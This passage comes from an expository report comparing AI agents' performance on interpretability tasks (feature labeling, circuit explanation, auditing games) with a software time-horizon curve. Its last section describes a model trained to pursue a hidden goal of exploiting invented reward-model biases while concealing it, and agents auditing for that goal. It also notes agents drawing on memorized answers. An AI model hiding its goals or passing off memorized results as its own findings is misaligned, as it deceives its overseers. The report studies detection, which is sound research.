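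Labeling errors would also be unlikely to be random. The all-or-nothing pattern in GPT-5's results holds across METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. Running a labeling agent twice and comparing the answers would therefore miss many of the errors.

For circuits, the length of the prompt raises the same issue. Anthropic wants to trace reasoning that runs to thousands of words. If human effort rose in proportion, going from 30 words to 3,000 would raise the time from three hours to 300, and the prediction for Opus 4.6 would fall from 70% to 13%. If the long circuit separated into a hundred independent pieces, each piece would still be a three-hour task. But later steps depend on earlier ones, so an error in one piece would probably make the pieces that build on it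 wrong too. The difficulty is likely to be somewhere between these two cases.

### Beyond the longest measured task

METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so the prediction for a 480-hour investigation extends the curve to 16 times that length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. Difficulty might level off if a long project is mostly a series of steps an agent can already do, or it might rise more steeply if early mistakes are hard to detect and undermine everything that follows. A steeper rise seems more likely in research, because a wrong premise can go unnoticed for weeks before an experiment reveals it.

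Scoring also becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes because the agent had not legitimately done the work. A lab that accepted an agent's circuit explanations without a similar review could easily overestimate how many were right.

A more basic worry is that human time may not predict agents' success on interpretability tasks at all. Nguyen and Fithian find that it predicts success well on METR's software tasks, but they cite other work where it does not. METR found only a low correlation for questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time had little predictive power across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If the same is true of interpretability, better estimates of human time would not make the table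 much more accurate. An agent might fail at a ten-minute labeling task because the concept is unfamiliar, but succeed at a ten-hour experiment that is mostly routine code.

Researchers could time several newcomers on a set of interpretability tasks and give the same tasks to agents. This would take little human time for labels and a manageable amount for circuits, but far more for full investigations. If four people each did the same 480-hour study, they would need 1,920 hours in total, about three quarters of all the human time behind METR's original paper, and the result would be a single point on the curve.

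## Experiments on labeling and finding features

Labeling a feature is the shortest of the four tasks, and the software curve predicts that an agent like Claude Opus 4.6 will succeed at it 90–95% of the time. Researchers have been automating this task since 2023, so we can check the prediction against their results.

### From active texts to a scored label

An automated labeler needs a record of where in a large body of text each feature is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built this record from 10 million tokens. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, noted how strongly it was active, and asked an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe the pattern. In one worked example from their instructions, the marked phrases include "over the moon"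 and "till the cows come home", and the label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

The label then gets a score. In the original method, simulation (described earlier), a second model uses the label to predict the feature's activity on new text. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. A harsher outside assessment, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found high error rates even among the most confident labels, and found that changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the labels implied.

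Some of these failures probably came from the neurons and not from GPT-4, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Telling these two causes apart requires cases where the right answer is known. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues, supplied artificial functions with known descriptions. A language model agent could test each function on inputs it chose before describing it. The agent often got the overall behavior right but missed local exceptions, and it failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately.

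Paulo and colleagues found that SAE features are easier to label than neurons. They also replaced simulation with two yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model judges whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Half of the test passages activated the feature, so guessing would score about 50%. The median label scored 74% on detection and 76% on fuzzing, compared with 51% for labels assigned at random. A quarter of the labels scored below 63% on detection.

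Labeling a million features this way would cost about $200, or roughly $26 for one layer of Gemma with 131,072 features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that checking each label by running detection on 100 passages with a similar model costs nearly 30 times as much as writing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a smaller gap for 540 features, with $5 spent on writing labels and $45 on scoring them.

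### What a good score can hide

Detection compares passages that activate a feature with random ones, which are usually easy to rule out. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but few random passages contain the word, so the mistake would barely affect the score. A harder test uses passages that activate similar features. Paulo and colleagues cite other work in which a significant fraction of labels failed to distinguish a feature from its close neighbors. A labeler that confused the Portuguese language with Portugal would fail in the same way.

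The label also depends on which passages the labeler is given. From only the passages where one feature was most active, Llama described the feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects things, and the label scored 74% on detection. From passages across the whole range of activity, it added cushions, enthusiasts ("buffs") and the television character Buffy, and the score rose to 93%. For another feature, the wider sample turned a clear label about food and leftovers into a vague one about articles and prepositions, and its detection score fell from 89% to 54%.

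Other features have no simple description in terms of the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes Gemma produce words related to reputation. It activates wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those passages have little else in common. A labeler that only reads the passages will struggle to describe this feature, however capable it is, but one that steers the model could find the pattern quickly.

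A good score also does not show that the model has learned anything interesting. According to a 2026 paper by Heap and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues cite, automated interpretability metrics do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

It is hard to say whether people would write better labels. Paulo and colleagues write that human labels score about the same as those from Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but EleutherAI's comparison used only one person, who labeled 35 features. EleutherAI adds that people may not be trying to write labels that do well on these tests. When people rated 81 labels directly, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods over many features but are a weak basis for trusting any one label.

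### Labelers that run experiments

The agent in *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests its explanations of a feature before labeling it, which a one-shot labeler never does. It reads the ten passages on which the feature is most active and writes four rival explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model and measures the feature's activity. It then accepts the explanation, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text. Once it has accepted or rejected every explanation, or has run out of turns, it combines the accepted ones into a label. The agent uses GPT-5 at every stage.

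A one-shot label described one feature in the open model Qwen3-4B as detecting negative contractions ending in "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", measured no activity, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature's label mentioned locks in multithreaded code, and the agent confirmed that the feature stayed inactive on a sentence about a door lock.

Han and colleagues compared these labels with one-shot labels, also by GPT-5, on ten features from each of 12 layers in three models. They had a language model write new sentences from each label alone, and counted how many activated the feature to at least half its peak level in the original passages. The average success rate across layers was 30% for one-shot labels (ranging from 9% to 75%) and 59% for the agent's labels (23% to 97%). On the older test of predicting activity in unseen text, the agent's labels raised the average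 correlation only from 0.64 to 0.71.

The smaller gain probably better reflects how much the labels improved. Many of the agent's labels quote words that activate the feature, which makes it easy to write a sentence that activates it. One label lists "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". Someone could use that list to write sentences that activate the feature even if it were also active on many words the agent never tried.

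Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's InterpAgent, described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, uses a similar loop. It starts from a one-shot label, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and measures the feature's activity on all of them. It then scores the label on seven measures and revises it to address the weakest, up to four times. In one case, the agent started with a label about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, then found through revision that the feature responded to informal French.

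One of the refined labels ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was compared with as many as four revisions, and if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first more often than chance would predict. The percentages therefore don't show that a typical revision is better than the original. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final label.

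Marin-Llobet and Ferrando found that refining a label with GPT-4o mini took about three minutes and 0.6 cents, compared with seven seconds and 0.02 cents for a single attempt. A stronger model would raise the price to about 12 cents per feature, or roughly $16,000 for a 131,072-feature layer. A large lab could easily pay that, so money doesn't prevent it from testing labels more thoroughly.

### Searching for a concept

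Researchers often start from a concept and need to find a feature for it. InterpAgent has a second loop for this. It takes groups of prompts, such as texts in different languages, measures every feature's activation on every prompt, and uses statistical tests to find features that are more active in one group. A language model then discards candidates that seem irrelevant or too general. For Semitic languages, the statistical tests returned 3,394 candidates, of which the language model kept six.

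Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also ran the search on a small model trained on Python code. Other researchers had spent about a day working out how this model closes quotation marks and identified four important neurons. InterpAgent found two of them in under two minutes. The researchers' time is one of the few human times available for work of this kind, but it isn't directly comparable, because they had to work out a circuit and InterpAgent was given prompts already sorted into single-quoted and double-quoted strings.

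SAEScientist-Bench, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, gives the agent a concept and the 131,072 features of one Gemma layer to choose from, but no sorted prompts. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including Turkish, cats, job postings and clinical symptoms, three of which appear at two different layers. The agent writes its own texts and sends up to 64 at a time to a tool that either lists the most active features or measures particular candidates. It has no internet access and at most 60 minutes per task. Ten agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 600 runs.

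The benchmark scores each submitted feature in three ways, using texts and prompts that the agents never saw. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on texts that express the concept. If the submitted feature's average position is *r* and that of the expert reference feature is *e*, the score is

100 × 2*e* / (*r* + *e*)

A feature as prominent as the expert's scores 100, and the maximum is 200. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4 because the feature it submitted had an average position of 643, compared with 13 for the expert's.

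Selectivity measures whether the feature is more active on texts that express the concept than on other texts, some of which are deliberately confusing. If *A* is the probability that a randomly chosen text expressing the concept activates the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen other text, the score is 100 × (2*A* − 1), with a minimum of zero. Sol's Portuguese feature was weak but perfectly selective, so it scored 100.

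For the steering score, the evaluators steer Gemma with the feature while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the concept appears in each answer. The evaluators subtract the average rating for unsteered answers or for answers steered in a random direction, whichever is higher, and rescale the difference to a 100-point scale. The overall score is the average of all three scores.

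| Submitted by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The top three agents are too close to separate, since Kimi K3's overall score varied by about two points between runs.

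### Good experiments, bad readings

The agents' mistakes often came after they had designed a sensible test. Opus 5's Portuguese feature, which was more active on English, is one example. On the clinical symptoms task, an agent running on GLM-5.2 wrote a patient history without symptoms as a control. Its chosen feature had an activity of 70.25 on that text, which suggests that the feature responded to the style of medical records. The agent dismissed the result as negligible and submitted the feature.

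Opus 5 also interpreted such a test correctly when it was looking for a cat feature. It found a candidate with an activity of 32.92 on a sentence about a sleeping cat, then tested it on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54). It concluded that the feature responded to the letters "cat", so it rejected that candidate and chose the same feature as the experts.

Opus 5 rarely failed because it couldn't find the expert's feature. It came across the feature in 57 of its 60 runs, submitted it in 25, and in another 27 measured it directly but chose a different one. Sonnet 5 submitted the expert's feature almost as often, in 24 runs, but in 21 others the feature appeared in a list and Sonnet 5 never tested it. More compute for searching would therefore not have fixed most of these choices.

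The agents could not test how well a feature steered Gemma before choosing it, because their tool reported only activations. Their choices also varied between runs. Steering with all three of Grok 4.6's submissions for each task and keeping the best would have raised its average steering score from 31.5 to 46.0. An agent with a steering tool might make much of that gain by itself.

Tan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80 between the overall scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of model capability. For steering alone, the correlation was 0.40. A reliable correlation could help forecast progress on interpretability from general progress, but these figures come from only four models. Four models ranked at random would produce a correlation of 0.80 or higher one time in six.

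### The expert reference

The expert baseline in this benchmark is a set of 20 features chosen by Tan and colleagues. They took features from public steering presets on Neuronpedia, an online database of features, where presets existed, and chose the rest by testing candidates on texts. They did not have people do the tasks with the same tool and the same one-hour limit.

The only preset Tan and colleagues name, the cat feature, probably explains little of the gap. A feature published because it steers well has an advantage on a steering test, but Opus 5 also found this one, and all ten agents got the same steering score on that task. A difference in the procedure may matter more. The evaluators adjusted the steering strength for the agents' own features so that trial outputs stayed coherent, but they kept the expert features at a fixed strength and didn't require them to pass that check.

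The expert's selectivity score is more clearly biased. Tan and colleagues selected the expert features using the evaluation texts, which almost guaranteed a score near 100. The agents never saw those texts, so their six-point deficit could easily overstate the difference between them and a person working under the same conditions.

The expert's choice is also not always the best one available. For real estate listings, two features that agents submitted raised the concept's presence by 90% and 94% of the maximum, while the expert's feature raised it by 39%. However, GPT-4o judged 32.5% and 52.5% of the resulting answers to be broken or incoherent, and the steering score does not penalize such answers. A researcher who wanted a usable control might reject all three features.

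### What this says about a horizon

SAEScientist-Bench cannot be used to estimate a time horizon. It doesn't report how long the tasks take people (the 60-minute limit applies to agents), and it gives scores without setting a pass mark. Timing people on the tasks would help, but all 20 involve much the same work and probably take similar amounts of time, so they would give a success rate at roughly one task length. Fitting a curve requires tasks of very different lengths.

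The results can still be compared loosely with the software curve. If a person needs an hour to find a good feature, which is only a guess, the curve for Opus 4.6 predicts success on about 82% of attempts. Opus 5, a newer model, submitted the expert's feature in 42% of its runs. Requiring a match with the expert is too strict, because other features can be as good or better, but the misread controls also suggest a success rate below the curve. The shortfall seems to come from errors in judging evidence, and task length is a poor measure of how hard that is.

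Labeling has a wider gap between producing output and being able to trust it. Software already writes millions of labels, each in seconds and more cheaply than any human team could. But with one-shot labels, only about 30% of sentences written from the label activated the feature strongly, and even after experiments only 59% did. Neither number is a success rate for whole labels, and some features may have no short, accurate description. Still, these results don't support the 90–95% that the curve predicts. The labeling experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may do better.

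On the present evidence, automated labels are reliable enough for finding features worth examining, but too unreliable for ruling out deception. A researcher who searches the labels for features to examine will usually discover a wrong label when looking at the feature itself. If a lab instead searched the labels for signs of deception and found none, it would miss any relevant feature that was mislabeled.

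## Experiments on tracing and explaining circuits

Explaining a circuit requires describing how multiple parts of a model work together, whereas a feature label describes only one part. Algorithms can already find, with little human help, the components that matter for a behavior, but agents have only recently begun to explain what those components do.

### Finding the components that matter

In the indirect-object task, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To find the components responsible, a researcher pairs this prompt with a contrast prompt that calls for a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives the drink. Activation patching runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one component's activity with its activity on the contrast prompt. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a component *S* as

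effect of *S* = *M*(original run) − *M*(run with *S* replaced)

Here *M* measures how well the model does the task, usually as the difference between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John". If replacing the component makes *M* drop, the component was helping the model answer "Mary".

This test is direct but slow, because each component needs its own run. It can also miss components that back each other up, since removing only one of them changes nothing. Testing every combination would find these components, but 30 components have more than a billion combinations.

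In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated a version of the test with an algorithm called automated circuit discovery (ACDC). It treats the model as a network of connections and works backwards from the output, patching each connection and deleting it if the effect is below a threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit, which depends on the threshold and the order of testing. Each connection still needs a separate run, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that exact patching scales poorly because larger models have many more connections.

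Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It calculates how sensitive *M* is to a small change in each connection, then multiplies this by the actual difference between the two prompts:

effect ≈ (sensitivity of *M* to the activity) × (activity on original prompt − activity on contrast prompt)

Two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, a calculation also used in training, give an estimate for every connection. The estimate assumes that *M* changes linearly with the activity, so it can be wrong where it doesn't.

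*Circuit Tracing* introduced Anthropic's attribution graphs, which use a similar calculation to connect features on a single prompt. The method keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why an attention head attended to the first. Extra nodes represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. With the tools released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), anyone can generate these graphs for several open models.

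A time horizon hardly applies to this work, because nobody would do the calculations by hand and the main limit is computing power. But the person or agent running the software still has to choose the prompts and decide what to measure. In the Lisbon example, a contrast prompt about Madrid could change both the city and the language, so the algorithm might return a mix of components for both.

### How good the algorithms are

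MIB tests these algorithms on four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The benchmark keeps a circuit of a given size intact, patches everything outside it, and calculates

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the difference in score between the right answer and the contrast answer. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does.

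Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe two ways to summarize faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports the best CPR result, using a method that learns a ranking of components. Each training step picks a circuit size at random and adjusts the ranking so that a circuit of that size, made from the top components, can do the task by itself. The method averaged 5.6 on MIB's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

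A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out components that suppress it. This is a good result for finding which components help, but Arad and colleagues suggest that CMD may be more useful for explaining what the model does.

By that measure, some tasks look almost solved. On Llama 3.1 8B, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.01 for indirect objects and arithmetic, 0.09 for multiple-choice questions and 0.18 for the harder science questions, while random circuits scored about 0.74. But both CMD and CPR give large circuits most of the weight, a problem Arora and colleagues point out for CPR. Circuits with less than 1% of the model's connections, which a person would have the best chance of understanding, make up only 1% of the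 area. An algorithm could find nothing useful at those sizes and score only 0.01 worse.

### Naming the parts of a graph

An attribution graph for one short prompt can contain hundreds of features. Researchers make it readable by grouping features with related meanings. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues formed groups for Texas, Dallas, capitals and saying "Austin". They then replaced the Texas group with a California group from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

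Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating a graph fully by hand can take one to two hours. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature and sort the descriptions into groups, which cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. To compare the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated, they gave a language model a group's description and ten texts, and asked it to pick the five texts that activated the group's features. It was right about 82% of the time for human groups and 82–84% for automatic ones, compared with 55% for random groups.

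For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing those groups made the right answer less likely, so they contributed to the model's answers. But GPT-5 mini was given the question, and the Texas step is easy to infer from the Dallas question alone. On arithmetic, where the steps are harder to guess, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. The pipeline also ignores how the features influence one another, so it labels the parts of a mechanism without explaining how they work together.

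Cheap annotation may be most useful for searching many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets. This cost roughly $50 if the graphs were small, and would take a person 1,000 to 2,000 hours. GPT-5.4 rated the graphs, and the researchers reviewed the ten that passed the filter and found two interesting. In one, features for rivers were active when the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The model seemed to be planning to name a river.

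In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole sequence from tracing to description. Their system groups neurons by which words in the prompt activate them and which answers they promote. On the capitals task, its descriptions of eight groups predicted the activating words about as well as human descriptions (an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the human ones) and predicted the effects on the answer better (0.81, compared with 0.65). The system generates several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best on this same test, which probably gave it an advantage over the human descriptions.

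### Agents on circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues gave their agent, HyVE, the harder task of running experiments to work out what each component does. HyVE observes a component, proposes a role for it, and designs and runs an intervention to test the proposal. If the result refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, with at most three attempts in total.

The benchmark has 84 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known program, such as reporting what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". These programs determine the true role of all 163 components, so agents cannot find the answers in published research, and the scoring does not depend on an earlier researcher's interpretation.

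| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role description (out of 100) | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common category for each type of component would be right 64% of the time. Attention heads only ever belong to two of the five categories, and the other components (MLP layers, which process each token separately) belong to the remaining three.

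The whole-task scores have a different weakness because the agents also saw examples of the transformer's inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 without HyVE's fixed steps. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same as HyVE with that model. Yet Claude Code intervened on the transformer in only 15 of the 31 tasks, and in four it never loaded the transformer.

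The role descriptions are therefore the best evidence of whether agents understood the circuits. Two language models graded each description as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the lower grade counted. These grades agreed well with human ones. Since a partly correct description earned half credit, Gemini's average of 59 means at most 59% of its descriptions were fully correct.

The stronger models mostly went wrong after they had proposed a role. Human graders rated GPT-5.4's test plans highest, at 1.71 out of 2, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Many of the errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape. Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but weaker plans (1.24).

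In one plan, an agent proposed to disable the attention head that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens and see whether the output changed. This could show that the head was necessary, but not how it worked. The head attends equally to all earlier tokens, but one agent described it as attending mainly to the "x" tokens, and the planned test could not show which description was correct. Newer models will probably make fewer coding errors, but it is less clear how quickly they will get better at designing tests that distinguish similar explanations.

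Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on the natural circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. They established the roles of ten components through their own interventions, and deliberately included four that looked important but had little causal effect. Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the roles correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions for the small transformers, got seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that merely matched the answer as a cause of it.

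Sonnet's work on one attention head is an example of a good test. Sonnet first proposed that the head carried the third number to the end of the prompt, but disabling the head did not change accuracy. It then proposed that the head was a backup. When it disabled the head together with two others that did the same job, accuracy fell significantly further. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but this result shows that an agent can correctly revise an explanation after a failed prediction.

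### Agents on published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested a similar agent, running on Claude Opus 4.1, on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. Each circuit had 8 to 64 components. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component, using the field's standard methods, and often wrote new prompts to test its ideas. Claude then grouped the components by function. To score the results, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the published ones.

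The agent's explanations agreed with the experts' fairly often, though rarely perfectly. The same was true of a much simpler system, in which the same model received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one attempt. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the scoring could not measure what they added. The score covers only the final explanation, so an agent gets no credit for ruling out alternatives along the way.

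Memorization is a more serious problem. When Haklay and colleagues asked Opus 4.1 about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed specific attention heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. The agent's memorization would have been easy to miss, because the agent never said it recognized the task, mostly avoided the published terminology and still made mistakes.

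An agent can also do well by guessing. One circuit tracks which object is in which box. Given a description of the task, Opus 4.1 came up with an algorithm close to the published one. The judge had only two to seven published roles to choose from for each circuit, so even a fairly vague guess could match the right one.

To test whether the agent was using its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results for the indirect-object circuit with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped substantially. An agent relying only on memory would have done just as well on noise, so this one did use the evidence. At lower noise levels, its accuracy may have held steady because it remembered the answer or because it could still detect the real pattern.

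The published explanations are not always reliable either. Besides the doubtful previous-token head described earlier, both systems found several heads in the box-tracking circuit whose behavior did not consistently fit their published roles. Scoring an agent by its agreement with experts would penalize it for noticing these mismatches.

### Scoring without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on experts' explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should barely change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each set separately between every pair of heads, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and averaged the two changes to get a distance between the heads.

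They then checked whether heads in the same group were close together. If *a* is a head's average distance to the rest of its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is

(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when a head is closer to its own group. The table shows averages for five of the circuits.

| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent | One-attempt system |
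|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random but usually less coherent than the experts'. The gap was widest for box tracking, the largest circuit, where even the agent's best run scored −0.09. Results varied a lot between runs, and on acronyms the best run scored 0.30, well above the experts' score. A lab could therefore run an agent several times and keep the most coherent grouping without knowing the right answer.

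The measure applies only to attention heads. A perfect grouping would score the same even if every group had the wrong description. The measure also can't distinguish a grouping that an agent discovered from one it remembered.

### Comparison with the software curve

The software curve predicted that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed 63–75% of the time on a circuit that takes a person a few hours to read. The three strongest models in Khan and colleagues' study did about as well, describing 63–83% of whole tasks correctly. But those scores are weak evidence that an agent can explain a circuit, because Claude Code could match HyVE without examining some of the circuits.

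The role descriptions suggest a lower success rate. At most 59% were fully correct, and a complete explanation needs every component to be right. If errors were independent, a model with that rate would fully explain a two-component circuit at most 35% of the time. On the Llama circuit, none of the three models got all ten components fully right. These results are closer to the 23–53% that the curve gave after allowing for a newcomer's slower pace, but the comparison is loose because Khan and colleagues did not time people or test Opus 4.6. Most of their circuits were also so small that a person might need less than two hours, in which case the curve would have given a higher success rate.

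Memorization makes published circuits unreliable for estimating a time horizon. Opus 4.1 could recite much of the indirect-object circuit, but it would be absurd to credit it with a task of several months for that. The problem is likely to grow as newer models train on more interpretability papers. Khan and colleagues have released their benchmark, so its answers could also end up in training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training new transformers on new programs and keeping the answers private, but they would still have to time people on the same circuits.

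## Testing hypotheses about models with planted secrets

Experimenters who plant a secret in a model know the right answer without relying on earlier research. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behavior or goal, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. They have to propose explanations, test them and drop the ones that fail. Both people and agents have played these games, in one case looking for the same hidden goal, so the games are the closest thing to a timed test of how well each can test hypotheses. They are easier than ordinary research in one respect, because the auditors usually know there is something to find.

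### A goal hidden in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Anthropic's March 2025 game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, four human teams investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic planted this goal. Anthropic first trained the model on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate, but others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

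To win, a team had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviors, not just notice one of them, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. The cause was that the model did whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Three of the four teams found it.

It is less clear how much interpretability contributed. The auditors used an SAE, but it had been trained on the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Some auditing methods did not use the model's internals. In one, the model continued a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about reward models.

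That method failed almost completely on a copy of the game. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same goal in Llama 3.3 70B by a slightly different route. The model also acted on five preferences they had left out of the later training, which suggests it had learned a goal and not just a list of habits. A standard SAE had a feature that was active on the planted documents and when the model added needless decimals or recommended films. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and nobody has tested whether an auditor who saw it would have guessed the goal.

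### Agents in the same game

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could talk to the Haiku model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single run found the hidden goal 13% of the time. The agent tended to stick to its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so both success rates may be lower on a new game.

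If runs were independent and the combining step always recognized a correct answer, four runs would be enough to reach 43%. Since Anthropic ran many, either the runs made the same mistakes or the combining step missed some correct answers.

Another Anthropic agent in the same project was given a description of a behavior and had to build a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The tasks used different behaviors, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but coming up with the right hypothesis seems to have been much harder for these agents than testing one. Khan and colleagues found the reverse in their circuit experiments, where stronger models went wrong mostly after they had proposed an explanation. This is probably because behaviors are easier to test than circuits. An auditor who suspects that a model favors chocolate can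 ask it for ten recipes, but checking what an attention head does takes a carefully designed intervention and working code.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), on the same hidden goal. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. A more accurate reconstruction is taken as a sign of a better description. They ran their auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game, which avoids the memorization that undermined tests on published circuits.

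In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, which labeled the behavior as a known bias of reward models.

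These results are not directly comparable with the 13% from 2025, so they don't show that agents made no progress in a year. The auditing model and its software had changed, and the grading gave more credit for evidence from inside the model.

Access to more data did not always help. Agents that could search only the pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and looked mostly there. A person who assumed this would have made the same mistake, which has little to do with skill at interpretability.

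### One game on the curve

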